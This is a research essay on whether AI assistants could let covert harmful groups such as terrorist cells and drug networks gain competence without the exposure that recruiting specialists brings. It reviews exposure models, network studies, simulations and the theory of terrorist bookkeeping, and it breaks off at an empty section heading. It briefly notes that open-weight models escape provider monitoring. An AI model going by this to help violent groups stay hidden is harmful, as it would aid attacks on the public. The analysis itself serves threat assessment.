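# Could AI assistants loosen the tradeoff between secrecy and competence in covert harmful groups?

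## What is the tradeoff between secrecy and competence?

A covert group is two or more people who pursue a harmful aim and must hide it from the authorities. Examples include terrorist cells, smuggling rings and political conspiracies. Such a group needs people, skills and a way to communicate, and each of these can expose it. A recruit may have second thoughts, or an outside specialist may wonder why the group is asking its questions. This creates the secrecy–competence tradeoff, in which steps that make the group harder to discover tend to make it less able to carry out its plan, and vice versa.

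Researchers have given this tradeoff several names. Van Elteren, Vasconcelos and Lees (2024) call it the security-efficiency trade-off in *Criminal organizations exhibit hysteresis, resilience, and robustness by balancing security and efficiency*. They contrast criminal organisations with lawful firms, which can look for customers and partners openly. In *Assessing the Terrorist Threat*, Volders (2016) uses the political scientist Jacob Shapiro's phrase "the terrorist dilemma".

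The Gunpowder Plot of 1605, in which English Catholics planned to blow up King James I and his Parliament, is an old example of this tradeoff. The group, led by Robert Catesby, recruited members to fill particular needs. According to UK Parliament's *People behind the plot*, Guy Fawkes joined as the gunpowder expert, and Ambrose Rookwood and Sir Everard Digby were brought in for their money. Francis Tresham, the most reluctant of the conspirators, joined on 14 October. Twelve days later, according to UK Parliament's *October 1605-1606*, Tresham's brother-in-law Lord Monteagle received an anonymous letter advising him to stay away from the state opening, and took it to the king's minister. Nobody knows who wrote the letter. UK Parliament's *Discovery and flight* names Tresham as the most likely author but also gives a theory that it came from someone in or near the government, so the case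 does not prove that a late recruit exposed the plot. Catesby thought one had, and he and Thomas Winter accused Tresham of informing. The group then met and decided to carry on.

### The terms

Operational security is what a group does, or refrains from doing, so that outsiders do not discover its plans. The glossary entry *operations security (OPSEC)* from NIST, the US standards institute, describes it more formally as a five-step process that starts with identifying critical information and ends with countermeasures. Refraining matters most for the tradeoff because it makes a group less competent, as when members avoid recruiting a useful person or asking a question.

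Competence is a group's ability to carry out its plan. It requires both coordination (acting together) and expertise (knowing how), and a group can have one without the other. Even an experienced organisation can fail to coordinate. Volders describes how, in February 2000, members of the Colombian guerrilla movement FARC killed nine hikers in a national park without their leaders' knowledge or consent, and the group lost popular support. Leaders can try to prevent such acts by supervising members more closely, but supervision takes communication, which outsiders can intercept. Gaps in expertise can also force a group to take risks. Van Elteren and colleagues model a criminal organisation as a set of roles, such as production, distribution and management, in which nobody benefits unless willing people fill every role. A group that lacks one skill may therefore have to bring in another person,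 even if that is risky.

Some of what such a person brings is tacit knowledge, practical know-how that is hard to write down and that people usually learn by practice or from one another. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, regard tacit knowledge as something that war zones supply and openly available AI does not. They cite press reports that people linked to Latin American drug cartels had joined Ukraine's International Legion to get drone training. According to the same reports, Ukrainian counterintelligence was investigating. This illustrates the tradeoff, because to learn from others, the trainees had to go where others could see them.

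An AI assistant is a general-purpose language model that a person uses for advice or as an agent that carries out computer tasks itself. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as a system that can use tools, act on its environment and pursue goals with little or no human oversight. Uplift is how much AI improves what people can do. The usual baseline is ordinary internet access, since a person without a chatbot still has a search engine. The report uses the related term marginal risk for the risk that a model adds to what existing models and other technologies already pose.

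AI providers use refusals, filters, monitoring and account bans as safeguards against misuse. Monitoring and account bans depend on someone operating the service, but anyone can download an open-weight model and run it without the developer's servers. Evidence about a hosted assistant's safeguards therefore may not apply to open-weight models.

### The arithmetic of exposure

A simple calculation shows why size matters. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that each member has a 2% chance a year of exposing the group, and that one member's slip has no bearing on another's. Each member then keeps the secret for a year with probability 0.98. All n members keep it with probability 0.98 multiplied by itself n times, and the chance that at least one of them gives it away is

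risk in one year = 1 − 0.98^n

| Members | Risk over one year | Risk over three years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0% | 5.9% |
| 2 | 4.0% | 11.4% |
| 5 | 9.6% | 26.1% |
| 10 | 18.3% | 45.5% |
| 50 | 64% | 95% |

In small groups, the risk of exposure grows almost in proportion to the number of members. In large groups, it levels off because it cannot exceed 100%. Time adds risk in the same way, so five people who keep a secret for three years run the same risk as fifteen who keep it for one. The number of possible contacts grows faster than the number of members. Two members make one pair, five make ten, and fifty make 1,225. If the danger comes more from conversations than from individual members, a large group in which everyone talks to everyone is at much greater risk than the table shows. Network research examines who actually talks to whom.

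The 2% is invented. For a published model of the same kind one can turn to Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, a physicist's attempt to test whether large alleged conspiracies, such as a faked moon landing, could have stayed secret. Grimes gives each conspirator a probability p of exposing the secret in a year and takes 1 − (1 − p)^N, for N conspirators, as the group's yearly rate of failure. A further formula, 1 − e^(−rate × years), turns the rate into the chance of exposure by a given date. (For five people at 2% this comes to 9.2% in a year instead of 9.6%; for fifty the gap is wider, 47% against 64%.)

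Grimes estimated p from three secrets that came out: the US National Security Agency's PRISM surveillance programme, the Tuskegee study that left men with syphilis untreated, and the FBI's unsound forensic work. The estimates range from about 4 to about 250 in a million per person per year. Even the highest is about one-eightieth of 2%.

These numbers do not apply to violent groups. Grimes deliberately used high headcounts to get a lower bound on p, and the people who kept these secrets were mostly employees of state institutions. The model also leaves out discovery by outsiders, a common way for jihadist plots in the United States to fail. START's *Jihadist Terrorist Plots in the United States* (2017), a brief from a terrorism research consortium at the University of Maryland, covers 121 plots between 1993 and 2017. Authorities or members of the public wholly or partly foiled 82% of them,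 most often through surveillance or informants. A realistic p would have to include the chance that an outsider notices a member, which depends on how hard the police are looking.

The model's assumption of independence is also a simplification. Grimes restates the model in *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories* (2021) and calls the process "memoryless", meaning that what happened last year has no effect on the chance of exposure this year. But in real investigations, one arrest often leads to others. Volders describes how Raymond Gilmour, a low-level driver for the Provisional IRA, made an ideal informant for the British because he was in regular contact with many members across Derry. According to the blog of the London university LSE, Watergate began with a handful of arrests during a burglary, followed by investigations, confessions and a president's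 resignation.

The formula gives the chance of a first exposure. A chain of arrests comes afterwards, so this kind of dependence mainly changes how much of the group a single slip destroys. If one event can expose everybody at once, such as an informant at a meeting that all attend, the formula may overstate the yearly chance for a large group, because fifty people then share one risk instead of each adding a separate one. The value of p also need not be the same for every member. A founder will probably approach trusted friends first and people like Tresham last, in which case the tenth recruit adds more risk than the second.

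### Moving along the tradeoff and loosening it

If the imaginary group of five lacks a skill, it can recruit a sixth person who has it. This raises the yearly risk from 9.6% to 11.4%. The group has moved along the tradeoff by accepting more risk for more competence. Covert groups have always been able to do this, with or without AI.

Suppose instead that an AI assistant supplies the skill and the group stays at five. If consulting the assistant adds no risk, the group becomes more competent while its risk stays at 9.6%, so the tradeoff loosens. But if the assistant's provider has a 2% chance each year of noticing and reporting the group, the assistant adds as much risk as the sixth member would. Kempkey and colleagues describe the optimistic case from the group's point of view, writing that AI combines "the adaptability of human guidance with the operational security of working alone".

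A group can also become more capable for reasons unrelated to secrecy, such as inheriting money or using software that has improved for everyone and speeds up its paperwork. Such a gain can look like a loosening of the tradeoff, because competence has risen and risk has not. The difference between what the members can do in hiding and what the same people could do if they had nothing to hide is the competence they lose to secrecy. Faster paperwork helps open and covert organisations alike, so it leaves that loss about the same. The loss shrinks if the covert group finds a substitute for an expert whom only an open organisation could safely have hired. Both kinds of gain may make a group more dangerous, but only the second bears on whether the tradeoff still holds.

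Kempkey and colleagues break the expected harm from catastrophic terrorism into attempt rate × success rate × severity. They judge that AI-assisted planning will probably raise the number of attempts and the share that succeed, while physical obstacles limit the severity. They say these judgements concern the direction of change, not its size, and hold only if violent groups get access to sufficiently capable systems. They do not separate attacks that fail because the attackers made mistakes from attacks that fail because the police stopped them, and using a single success rate makes it hard to do so. That rate could rise through better plans alone, even if the risk of discovery stayed the same or rose somewhat.

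### What would count as evidence

Comparing small groups with large ones is the obvious test, and it gives confusing results. START's *Temporal Sequencing, Incident Sophistication, and Terrorist Outcomes* (2016) covers 504 plots in the United States between 1980 and 2015. Of the plots with one participant, 50% succeeded at least partly, compared with 61% of those with two or three participants and 73% of those with four or more. The pattern in England and Wales is similar but weaker. Nottingham Trent University's *Differences between lone, pair and group terror attackers analysed in study* (2024) reports that 30% of lone attackers completed their plan, compared with 40% of those in pairs and 41% of those in groups. The sample included only twenty people who had acted in pairs, so the 40% represents eight people.

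These figures are the opposite of what we would expect if more people simply meant more exposure, and exposure decided the outcome. Yet START also found that success fell from 68% in plots with two or fewer known preparatory acts to 23.5% in plots with more than ten. The researchers suggest that helpers divide the preparations, so each attracts less notice, but they call this explanation largely conjecture. I would not rely heavily on the count of preparatory acts either way, because it comes from court cases, and the police presumably investigate the plots they have stopped most thoroughly.

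The 2017 START brief points in the opposite direction on group size. Of its 121 jihadist plots, 25 (about 21%) had some success. The share was 63% among true or possible lone actors, people who plan and carry out an attack without accomplices or direct outside guidance. These cases were rare. Two thirds of the plots involved a single person, but only 14% were the work of someone with no direct guidance and no face-to-face contact with supposed sympathisers. Many of the other single plotters were in touch with someone, in some cases an undercover officer, so counting only the plotters is a poor measure of their exposure.

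Plots also differ in difficulty, which makes success rates harder to interpret. In the 2017 data, the foiled plots included more bombings and the successful ones more armed assaults, so comparing lone actors with groups partly means comparing simple plans with complicated ones. Groups may also use better tools to attempt harder plans. If a group did this with an AI assistant and was discovered as often as before, the success rate would not change even though the tradeoff had loosened.

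Evidence that AI loosens the tradeoff would therefore have to show that fewer people, with fewer contacts, carried out comparable plans without being discovered more often. It would also have to show that AI caused this change and that an internet search would not have had the same effect. A shift towards smaller groups would not be enough, because the share of American plots carried out by one person had been rising since the mid-1990s, decades before AI chatbots were available. Records of an attacker's conversations with an AI assistant would not be enough either, unless the assistant replaced a person whom the attacker would otherwise have needed.

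No single kind of study can supply all of this. An uplift experiment can hold the task fixed and measure expertise precisely, but its participants have nothing to hide and nobody is looking for them. Criminal cases involve real secrecy and real police, but they leave out undiscovered plots that their members abandoned, so researchers cannot use these cases alone to work out how often groups of a given size escape notice.

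## Do models and network data bear the tradeoff out?

Sociologists were writing about the drawbacks of secrecy long before anyone had data on them. *The Sociology of Secrecy and of Secret Societies* (Simmel, 1906) begins with the point that all relationships depend on people knowing something about each other. A merchant knows that his trading partner wants to buy at low prices and sell at high ones, and a teacher knows roughly what a pupil can be expected to have learned. Members of a covert group must work together while keeping much of this knowledge from outsiders, and sometimes from one another. *The shaping of covert social networks* (Fielding, 2016) reports that Simmel expected such societies to be centralised. In a centralised network, most members have ties to a small number of well-connected people.

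Bonnie Erickson's *Secret Societies and Social Structure* (Social Forces, 1981) argued that the structure of a covert network depends on its circumstances. Her cases, as recounted in Oliver's (2014) review *Covert networks*, ranged from the underground in Auschwitz to marijuana users in Cheltenham. In Auschwitz, a few people controlled recruitment and the network was centralised, while among the marijuana users both control and the network were dispersed. Fielding draws a more general idea from Erickson, that centralisation follows resources, so a network forms around a few members only if they hold what the others need. Two groups with equally strong reasons to hide could then have quite different structures.

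In *The Efficiency/Security Trade-off in Criminal Networks* (2007), Carlo Morselli, Cynthia Giguère and Katia Petit argued that groups differ in their time to task, or how long they can wait between actions. Drug traffickers need regular income, so they have to keep talking to suppliers, couriers and buyers. Terrorists may spend years on a single attack, so they can communicate less. Profit-seeking networks should therefore favour efficiency, while terrorist networks should favour security. Most later researchers have worked with this contrast. In this literature, "efficiency" mostly means ease of communication, which is closer to coordination than to expertise.

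The argument is plausible, but the original evidence for it was thin. Oliver points out that Morselli and colleagues relied on one terrorist network, the one around the September 11 hijackers as mapped by Valdis Krebs, and one criminal network, a drug importation ring called Caviar. Ünal (2018), in *Do terrorists make a difference in criminal networks*, compared ten networks in Turkey, five of them drug networks affiliated with the Kurdish militant group PKK and five with no such link. On average, the PKK networks leaned only slightly more towards security, but both types favoured efficiency, and Ünal found no clear structural difference when comparing individual networks.

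This finding is less of a problem for the theory than it first appears, because the militants in Ünal's sample were trafficking drugs and so had a trafficker's time to task. Ünal concludes that a network's objective dominates its structure, much as Morselli and colleagues would have predicted. Time to task can also shrink, and even a group that can wait for years eventually has to coordinate. *Dynamic Patterns of Terrorist Networks* (McMillan, Felmlee and Braines, 2020) followed eleven Islamist attack networks and found that they tended to become better connected as an attack approached, with the most central members gaining still more ties.

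### Putting the tradeoff into a formula

Mathematical models make it possible to say exactly what a group gives up. Lindelauf, Borm and Hamers (2009), in *The influence of secrecy on the communication structure of covert networks*, treat a covert group as a graph g, a set of people joined by lines of communication. They score it by

μ(g) = S(g) · I(g)

The information measure I(g) measures how easily members can reach one another. It compares the total number of steps that messages need between all pairs of members with the smallest possible total, and it equals 1 when everyone talks directly to everyone else. The secrecy measure S(g) is the expected share of the group that stays hidden when outsiders discover one member. It depends on how likely each member is to be discovered and how many others that discovery exposes. Unlike the earlier exposure arithmetic, S(g) therefore includes the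 damage after a first slip.

Both measures depend on the same lines of communication, so raising one tends to lower the other. If everyone talks to everyone, I(g) reaches its maximum, but the discovery of one member may expose the whole group and bring S(g) down to zero. Removing lines raises S(g), but messages then take longer routes, and if the group removes too many, some members can no longer reach the others. Multiplying the two scores favours networks that balance them. A network that scores 0.9 on one measure and 0.1 on the other gets 0.09, while one that scores 0.5 on both gets 0.25. The product comes from John Nash's theory of bargaining, with secrecy and information in place of the two parties seeking a compromise.

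The best compromise depends heavily on the assumptions. In the 2008 discussion paper of the same title, Lindelauf and colleagues first assume that every member is equally likely to be exposed. The best network then has either a single central person or direct links between all members, depending on how likely outsiders are to detect a given communication. If a member's risk depends instead on their position in the network, the best network resembles a set of cells. A tradeoff therefore exists under the model's assumptions, but the model does not predict a single shape for covert groups.

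The model also leaves out expertise. I(g) measures how many steps a message travels but not whether the recipient knows the answer, so a specialist counts in the model only as one more person who could be discovered.

Baccara and Bar-Isaac (2006), in *How to Organize Crime*, look at a different benefit of sharing information. Members of a criminal organisation cannot take each other to court, so they need another way to enforce agreements. In the model, each member holds incriminating information, such as their identity or whereabouts, and may reveal it to others. The members then repeatedly choose whether to do something that burdens them individually but benefits everybody. If Ann has revealed her information to Bob, he can punish her for shirking, which gives her a reason to cooperate. But the authorities will also catch Ann if they catch Bob.

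In a small example from the paper, the organisation gains 1 from Ann's disclosure to Bob and loses 2 for each member caught, and the authorities have an independent 1 in 4 chance of detecting each person. The disclosure does extra damage only when they detect Bob and would otherwise have missed Ann, which happens with probability 1/4 × 3/4 = 3/16. The expected loss is therefore 2 × 3/16 = 3/8, which is less than the benefit of 1, so the organisation gains from the disclosure. If the benefit were small enough or the loss large enough, it would do better if its members told each other nothing.

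Baccara and Bar-Isaac find that no information sharing, sharing in pairs and a hierarchy can each be optimal, depending on how the authorities look for members. They suggest this explains why observers have described the Mafia as a hierarchy and modern terrorist groups as cells. They also find, counterintuitively, that authorities who investigate all members equally sometimes do worse than those who leave one member uninvestigated, because leaving one out can push the organisation into a less cooperative structure.

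Both models make the strong assumption that someone chooses the whole network, though the people in it may not know how many others are involved. Oliver warns against describing covert networks as if their members had designed them, because there is a lack of evidence that any member can see the whole network. The models are better read as describing what a well-informed planner would give up for secrecy.

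### Price-fixers and drug traffickers

Some of the best early data on covert networks come from price-fixing conspiracies among makers of heavy electrical equipment. Vice-presidents of General Electric and Westinghouse appeared in federal court in Philadelphia over the price-fixing in February 1961, as Geis describes in *White Collar Crime*. The wider case involved 40 manufacturers and more than 20 product lines, according to OpenScienceASAP's *Review of “The Social Organization of Conspiracy”*. In the 1993 article under review, Wayne Baker and Robert Faulkner reconstructed who had communicated with whom in three of the conspiracies, which covered switchgear, transformers and turbines.

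Baker and Faulkner expected the product to matter because conspirators need little information to fix the price of fairly standard equipment, while turbines are more complicated and give them more to discuss. They concluded that concealment shaped the networks more than efficiency did, but that the amount of information a conspiracy had to process also made a difference. Oliver lists their study as evidence that complex aims go with more centralised networks. This suggests that a difficult task limits how far a group can disperse to stay secret.

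The networks were also less sparse than many theorists would have expected. Density, the share of all possible pairs of members who are in contact, was 23.3%, 32.4% and 35.5% in the three conspiracies. Oliver reports that Baker and Faulkner took these figures to disprove the idea that covert networks are sparse. But researchers haven't agreed on what counts as sparse. Oliver cites one study that found a density of 9% in a Turkish network and another that treated 43% as high. Large networks also tend to have lower densities because a person can keep up with only so many others, so differences in density between cases may mostly reflect size.

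Comparing a network with its own past avoids some of this difficulty, but such data are rare because police seldom keep collecting them after arresting a central figure. Berlusconi (2021), in *Come at the king, you best not miss*, found an exception in Operation Cicala, a two-year Italian investigation into a network that brought cocaine and hashish to Italy through Spain. An anti-mafia directorate in Reggio Calabria was monitoring the network. In June 2009, its counterpart in Trento had the best-connected member, whom Berlusconi calls N3, arrested. The two police teams had failed to coordinate. Reggio Calabria continued its investigation for another year, so Berlusconi could compare a 217-day period before the arrest with two 197-day periods after it.

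| | Before the arrest | First period after | Second period after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members observed | 63 | 68 | 55 |
| Ties between them | 146 | 110 | 91 |
| Density | 7% | 5% | 6% |
| Average ties per member | 4.63 | 3.24 | 3.31 |
| Centralisation (0 to 1) | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.28 |

After the arrest, the network became sparser and less centralised, and its business shrank. In the first period the traffickers had organised nine consignments of cocaine and one of hashish, of which the police seized half. In the second they completed one import of 6.8 kilos of cocaine. They organised three more consignments in the first half of 2010, before the police arrested most of the traffickers that July. Berlusconi interprets this as a move towards security at the expense of efficiency, which the tradeoff predicts when the risk of arrest rises.

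Other explanations could account for part of the change. N3 had 26 ties, more than anyone else. Removing him and his ties from the first network lowers the average from 4.63 ties per member to 3.87, which is more than half of the observed fall. That part of the fall would have occurred even if the remaining members' views of risk had not changed. The group also lost his Romanian suppliers and his transport company, which had carried many of the drugs, so some of the decline in business may reflect lost capacity rather than caution. The number of intercepted calls had begun to fall in May, a month before the arrest. Only 27 of the first 63 members appear in the second period, so the comparison is partly between different people.

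Studies of other drug networks do not all agree. Berlusconi notes that a simulation by Duijn and colleagues predicted the opposite, that networks focus more on efficiency after the police intervene. Bright and Delaney studied a trafficking network that the police watched continually but never directly targeted, and it moved from security towards efficiency as it tried to raise its profits. This last case fits with Cicala if networks respond to the pressure that their members feel.

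### A simulated drug clan

In a simulation, researchers can vary an organisation's caution while keeping everything else the same. For *A simulation approach to assess law enforcement intervention impact*, Manzi and Calderoni (2026) built one from a 984-page court order about the Di Lauro clan, a cocaine-trafficking group in Naples. Each simulated organisation starts with 44 members, who buy, package and sell cocaine day by day for five years. Each organisation has one of three profiles. Secure ones recruit people they trust, hold smaller stocks and pass up more purchases. Efficient ones recruit for skill, hold larger stocks and accept more risk. Intermediate ones fall in between. The researchers ran each combination of profile and police action 1,000 times.

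Without any large police operation, about 85% of efficient organisations were still active after five years, compared with fewer than half of the secure ones, so caution itself made organisations less likely to survive. The researchers then had the police carry out one identical operation against every organisation after two years, arresting a fixed share of the members and seizing their drugs.

| Share of members arrested | Secure organisations still active | Efficient organisations still active |
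|---|---|---|
| 10% | 16.5% | 49.1% |
| 20% | 15.2% | 36.0% |
| 40% | 14.9% | 19.2% |
| 60% | 12.4% | 10.4% |

Efficient organisations did better in all but the harshest case. But when Manzi and Calderoni made the police more likely to find conspicuous organisations, secure organisations survived more often at every level of arrests except the lowest. Secure organisations faced about one large operation on average, compared with about two and a half for efficient ones, and each operation against an efficient organisation caught a larger share of its members.

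The model assumes that secure organisations are less exposed, so this result doesn't prove that secrecy is an advantage under pressure. Manzi and Calderoni acknowledge the assumption, explaining that efficient organisations would otherwise win automatically. The simulation does show how large the difference in exposure must be before the benefits of caution outweigh its drawbacks, and here it had to be considerable. Even the routine risk of losing one member in a given month was 10% for secure organisations and 90% for efficient ones.

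The choice of profiles matters too. The model places organisations on a scale from 0 (maximum security) to 1 (maximum efficiency), and the three profiles sit at 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. In a footnote, Manzi and Calderoni report that more than 95% of organisations at 0 and 0.2 collapsed whatever the police did, while only about 20% of those at 1 collapsed, even under intensive enforcement. They left these settings out of the main analysis because the outcomes were nearly always the same. But the most reckless organisations did very well, which we would not expect under a strict tradeoff.

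About 97% of the simulated collapses had an economic cause, though arrests often led to the economic problems. A trafficking business has to pay wages every week and can fail by being too cautious. A small violent group with no payroll may be able to stay cautious much longer, so the survival figures are weak evidence about such groups. More generally, they illustrate that a group can hide so well that it can no longer do what it set out to do.

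### Does secrecy shape these networks at all?

The sociologist Nick Crossley argues that early researchers were too quick to assume that the wish to avoid capture would give networks a particular structure. Empirical studies have since found wide variation. The British suffragettes' network seems to have become sparser as the movement grew more militant, as the theory would suggest. The Provisional IRA tried to divide itself into cells in the early 1970s, but according to insiders, many members of different cells already knew each other, which often defeated the attempt. People bring their families, neighbours and old friends into covert groups, and those ties remain when a leader divides the group into cells.

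Crossley also explains how density can both help and harm a group. Members of a dense network trust each other more and can keep an eye on one another, so they are less likely to defect. But a member who does defect knows more people and can do more damage. Researchers who find a dense network can therefore call it efficient or secure, and Oliver's review includes studies that do each. Berlusconi similarly treats clusters in which everybody knows everybody as a sign of efficiency in general, but of security when the members are relatives. Unless researchers say beforehand which pattern would count against the tradeoff, they can make almost any network fit it. Manzi and Calderoni tried to avoid this by defining secure and efficient behaviour before running the simulation.

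Fielding goes further and doubts that covertness distinguishes organised crime networks. Their structure may depend on the work they do, as it does in lawful businesses. A protection racket, for example, would need more people and more frequent contact than a wholesale drug operation. Its members may even want some of their activities known, since an extortionist who threatens one shopkeeper has a reason to let others hear about it. Many lawful organisations also keep secrets, including firms with confidential products, and Fielding complains that nobody has properly compared covert networks with similar open ones.

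The few studies that come close to testing this disagree. Oliver mentions a study of a multiplayer online game by Keegan and colleagues, in which covert participants had fewer ties than others, and a study of child exploitation websites by Westlake and colleagues that found the reverse. Most social networks are sparse anyway, so a criminal network's sparseness may have nothing to do with secrecy.

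If this criticism is right and a group's structure mainly reflects its task, secrecy reduces competence less than the theory implies, and a new tool would have less competence to restore. Fielding's argument is strongest for established criminal businesses, which may operate for years in places where officials take bribes and neighbours stay quiet. It applies less well to a small group preparing one violent act, which has no customers and no reason to be known before it strikes. McMillan and colleagues found that in such groups the pressure to coordinate appears mainly towards the end.

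### The groups that nobody caught

Researchers mostly know about covert networks because the police investigated them, and this affects nearly every finding above. Suppose there are 100 tightly connected groups and 100 loosely connected ones, and the police catch 60 of the tight groups and 20 of the loose ones. A researcher who studies the 80 caught groups will find that three quarters are tight and may conclude that covert groups prefer efficiency, even though two thirds of the 120 that escaped are loose. The theory is about how likely each kind of group is to be caught, but the researcher cannot discover that tight groups were three times as likely to be caught, because the court files contain no record of the groups that escaped.

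Missing information also distorts the picture of each network. The people the police targeted in Operation Cicala had significantly more ties than other members in all three periods. The police may have picked out the best-connected members, or the targets may look well connected because the police were listening to them. Berlusconi controls for targeting but acknowledges that the statistical models assume complete data, which criminal records are unlikely to provide. Investigators may also have missed new members and new shipments after N3's arrest, in which case the actual decline would be smaller than it appears.

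Investigators also map different kinds of covert groups in different ways. They usually map a trafficking ring while it is operating, often from months of intercepted conversations. They map many terrorist networks only after an attack, by working outwards from the attackers, as with the September 11 hijackers. Two years of police wiretaps will tend to reveal more contacts than a later reconstruction. Some of the difference that Morselli and colleagues found between traffickers and terrorists could therefore come from how each network was observed.

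## Why do leaders risk exposure to control their members?

Some leaders of covert groups write down a surprising amount. In the late 1990s Abu Hafs al-Masri, al-Qa'ida's military commander, sent a list of six complaints to Abu Khabab, an explosives expert who worked with the group. One was that Abu Khabab had received 75,000 rupees for a family trip to Egypt, booked air tickets for 40,000 and kept the rest. *Moral Hazard, Discipline, and the Management of Terrorist Organizations* (Shapiro and Siegel, 2012) quotes the note from captured papers and asks why people in hiding would argue about expenses in writing.

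Jacob Shapiro's *The Terrorist's Dilemma* (2013) treats such paperwork as a response to an agency problem, in which leaders struggle to get members with their own aims to do what the leaders want. Leaders have to delegate, and secrecy makes it hard for them to check what members are doing. Orders, reports, accounts and punishments help leaders control members, but they also create contacts and records that investigators can use. Most network models leave out this reason for communicating because they assume that all members want the same thing.

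### What leaders and members disagree about

The most dangerous disagreements are about violence. Shapiro (2008), in *Bureaucracy and Control in Terrorist Organizations*, argues that people who are good at violence often want more of it than is politically useful. Lenin complained about this in Russia, and the Provisional IRA had the same trouble with its combat units. Members in hiding also know less than their leaders about the political situation. During the Islamist uprising in Syria from 1979 to 1982, local cells repeatedly carried out attacks that the leaders abroad opposed. Members who see few outsiders may also come to value action for its own sake. Leaders of al-Qa'ida in Iraq told a cell in Ramadi to be more careful about whom it killed, warning that "people will start fighting us in the streets".

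Members do not always want more violence than their leaders do. Hamas leaders in Amman authorised attacks by the group's military wing when political leaders in Gaza wanted to lie low. This case fits poorly with a theory that assumes a single leader, because the military wing had two sets of leaders who wanted different things.

Money causes quieter disputes. Shapiro and Siegel observe in *Underfunding in Terrorist Organizations* that operatives often run short of money while their organisations seem to have plenty. They suggest that middlemen skim some of it, and that leaders cannot easily prevent this because close monitoring would be a security risk. In a review of Shapiro's book, Marone (2014) distinguishes two tradeoffs, one between security and financial efficiency (value for money, not ease of communication) and the other between security and control over targets.

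### Why keep records?

A leader who suspects a member of slacking or stealing usually has little evidence. Attacks often fail through bad luck, so one failure is weak evidence against the person responsible. A record of past work helps the leader tell an unlucky member from an unreliable one. Shapiro and Siegel give two further reasons for keeping records. Few people are willing to join, so leaders need punishments short of expulsion and have to remember who is being punished for what. The police may also kill or capture the leader, and without records the successor would not know how members had behaved.

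Shapiro and Siegel build a model in which a leader chooses between a better and a worse middleman. The leader may do best by sometimes using the worse one, even at some immediate loss, because the threat of losing work motivates the better one. This only works if both sides remember what happened before. The model may therefore explain why covert groups keep records, and why they keep members they know to be unreliable. Members can remember past dealings without writing them down, but they can also reveal them under questioning.

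Some paperwork serves to coordinate members, which is necessary even when they are loyal. In *The Business Habits of Highly Effective Terrorists*, Shapiro (2013) recounts that Gerry Bradley of the Provisional IRA required daily reports from his subordinates in Belfast in 1973 so that their operations would not conflict.

Records are dangerous to keep, whatever the reason for them. In November 1986 French police found a large cache of papers belonging to the Basque group ETA in a chair factory, and French and Spanish police used them in a series of damaging raids. When French police captured one of ETA's top leaders the following year, he was carrying a chart of the group's structure.

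### When does the theory predict tight control?

*Models of Terrorist Organization* (Shapiro, 2013) reduces the problem to a leader, an operative and two attacks. The leader and the operative each prefer one of two targets, and they disagree with probability ρ. Before the first attack, the leader can give an order, but the added security risk lowers his payoff by c. After the attack, he can punish the operative and replace her with someone less likely to disagree with him (probability ρ₂). Punishment lowers his payoff by s and hers by r. An attack on the preferred target is worth b to the leader and t to the operative. Both multiply the value of the second attack by δ, a number between 0 and 1 that is lower when the authorities are more likely to stop them whatever they do.

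Tight control depends on three conditions. The operative must prefer to obey now and choose for herself next time, rather than choose for herself now and accept the punishment:

r ≥ (1 − δ)t

The leader's threat must also be credible. Punishment has to be cheap enough that he would use it against disobedience. But if it is too cheap, he will replace even obedient operatives in the hope of finding better ones, and nobody will have a reason to obey:

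ρ − ρ₂ ≤ s/(δb) < 1 − ρ₂

Finally, the order must be worth the risk of sending it:

c ≤ ρ[s + b(1 − δ(1 − ρ₂))]

If the leader gives no order, the operative chooses the wrong target with probability ρ. If she does, he loses b from the mistake and s from punishing her, but her replacement will probably choose better next time.

Suppose b = 1, δ = 0.5, ρ = 0.4, ρ₂ = 0.2 and s = 0.2. The leader will accept a loss of security of up to 0.4 × (0.2 + 0.6) = 0.32, or about a third of the value of a well-chosen attack. If the right target is worth twice as much to him, the limit rises to 0.56. If the chance of disagreement falls to 0.25 instead, the limit falls to 0.20.

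The theory therefore predicts tight control when the wrong attack would do the group great political damage and operatives are likely to misjudge what the leader wants. It predicts looser control when operatives disagree with the leader so strongly that no punishment available to the leader would make them obey, because an order would then only add risk. Police pressure can loosen or tighten control. Intercepting messages makes control riskier, but measures that hurt a group equally whether or not its leaders communicate can lead them to tighten control. Shapiro thinks this helps explain why many groups centralise after a crackdown.

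A group does not meet these conditions if its leader gives no orders but punishes bad choices afterwards, or lets operatives do as they like. David Ervine, a former bomb-maker for the Ulster Volunteer Force (UVF), a loyalist paramilitary group, told Shapiro that an admiral need not worry about a sailor coming off watch and shooting him. "My admiral did have that concern," he said. He said the UVF's leaders would have ended the violence well before the 1994 ceasefire if they had not feared their own members, though Shapiro notes that Ervine had an interest in saying so.

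The model does not always predict tight control when its conditions are met. With the same numbers, the leader may instead stay silent, depending on what he and the operative expect of each other, and Shapiro says little about which outcome to expect. A loosely run group is therefore weak evidence against the theory.

### Memoirs and captured papers

To find out how common these problems are, Shapiro and Siegel collected 90 memoirs by people who had taken part in terrorist groups since 1880. Of these, 57 described serious agency problems, 65 described at least three levels of authority, and 25 mentioned records that could have helped the authorities. Shapiro's book extends the collection to 108 memoirs from 40 groups. The memoirs give stronger evidence of disagreement within groups than of record-keeping, though memoirists may well leave out records because they are dull to write about. The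 sample also includes large insurgencies such as the Kenyan Mau Mau, whose commanders had to give village leaders receipts for food, and a cell of five people would have much less need for receipts.

Al-Qa'ida in Iraq is the best single example of leaders taking this risk. In October 2007, coalition forces captured 109 documents near Sinjar, close to the Syrian border, from the group's successor, the Islamic State of Iraq. More than half were standard forms or followed a common format. One rule required two signatures for every payment, one for receiving the money and another for showing how it was spent. The leaders knew such records were dangerous. A memo told local leaders to send in their information each week and not to "keep any information" themselves.

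Shapiro had developed the theory before these papers became available, so he used them to test it. Local support for the group had begun to fall in the summer of 2006, which made indiscriminate violence and theft more damaging to the group. The theory predicts that leaders will then tighten control, and the paperwork did become more detailed. A report from late 2006 covered nearly two months and grouped expenses into broad categories. One from early 2007 covered fifteen days and listed each payment separately.

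This fits the theory, but the documents are not a random sample, and Shapiro could date only 37 of them with relative certainty. Other explanations are also possible. The group declared itself a state in October 2006, and an organisation that wants to look like a government has other reasons to introduce forms. Shapiro also suggests that some of the accounts may have been meant to convince a sceptical public that the group was honest with money.

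### Russia, Northern Ireland and Palestine

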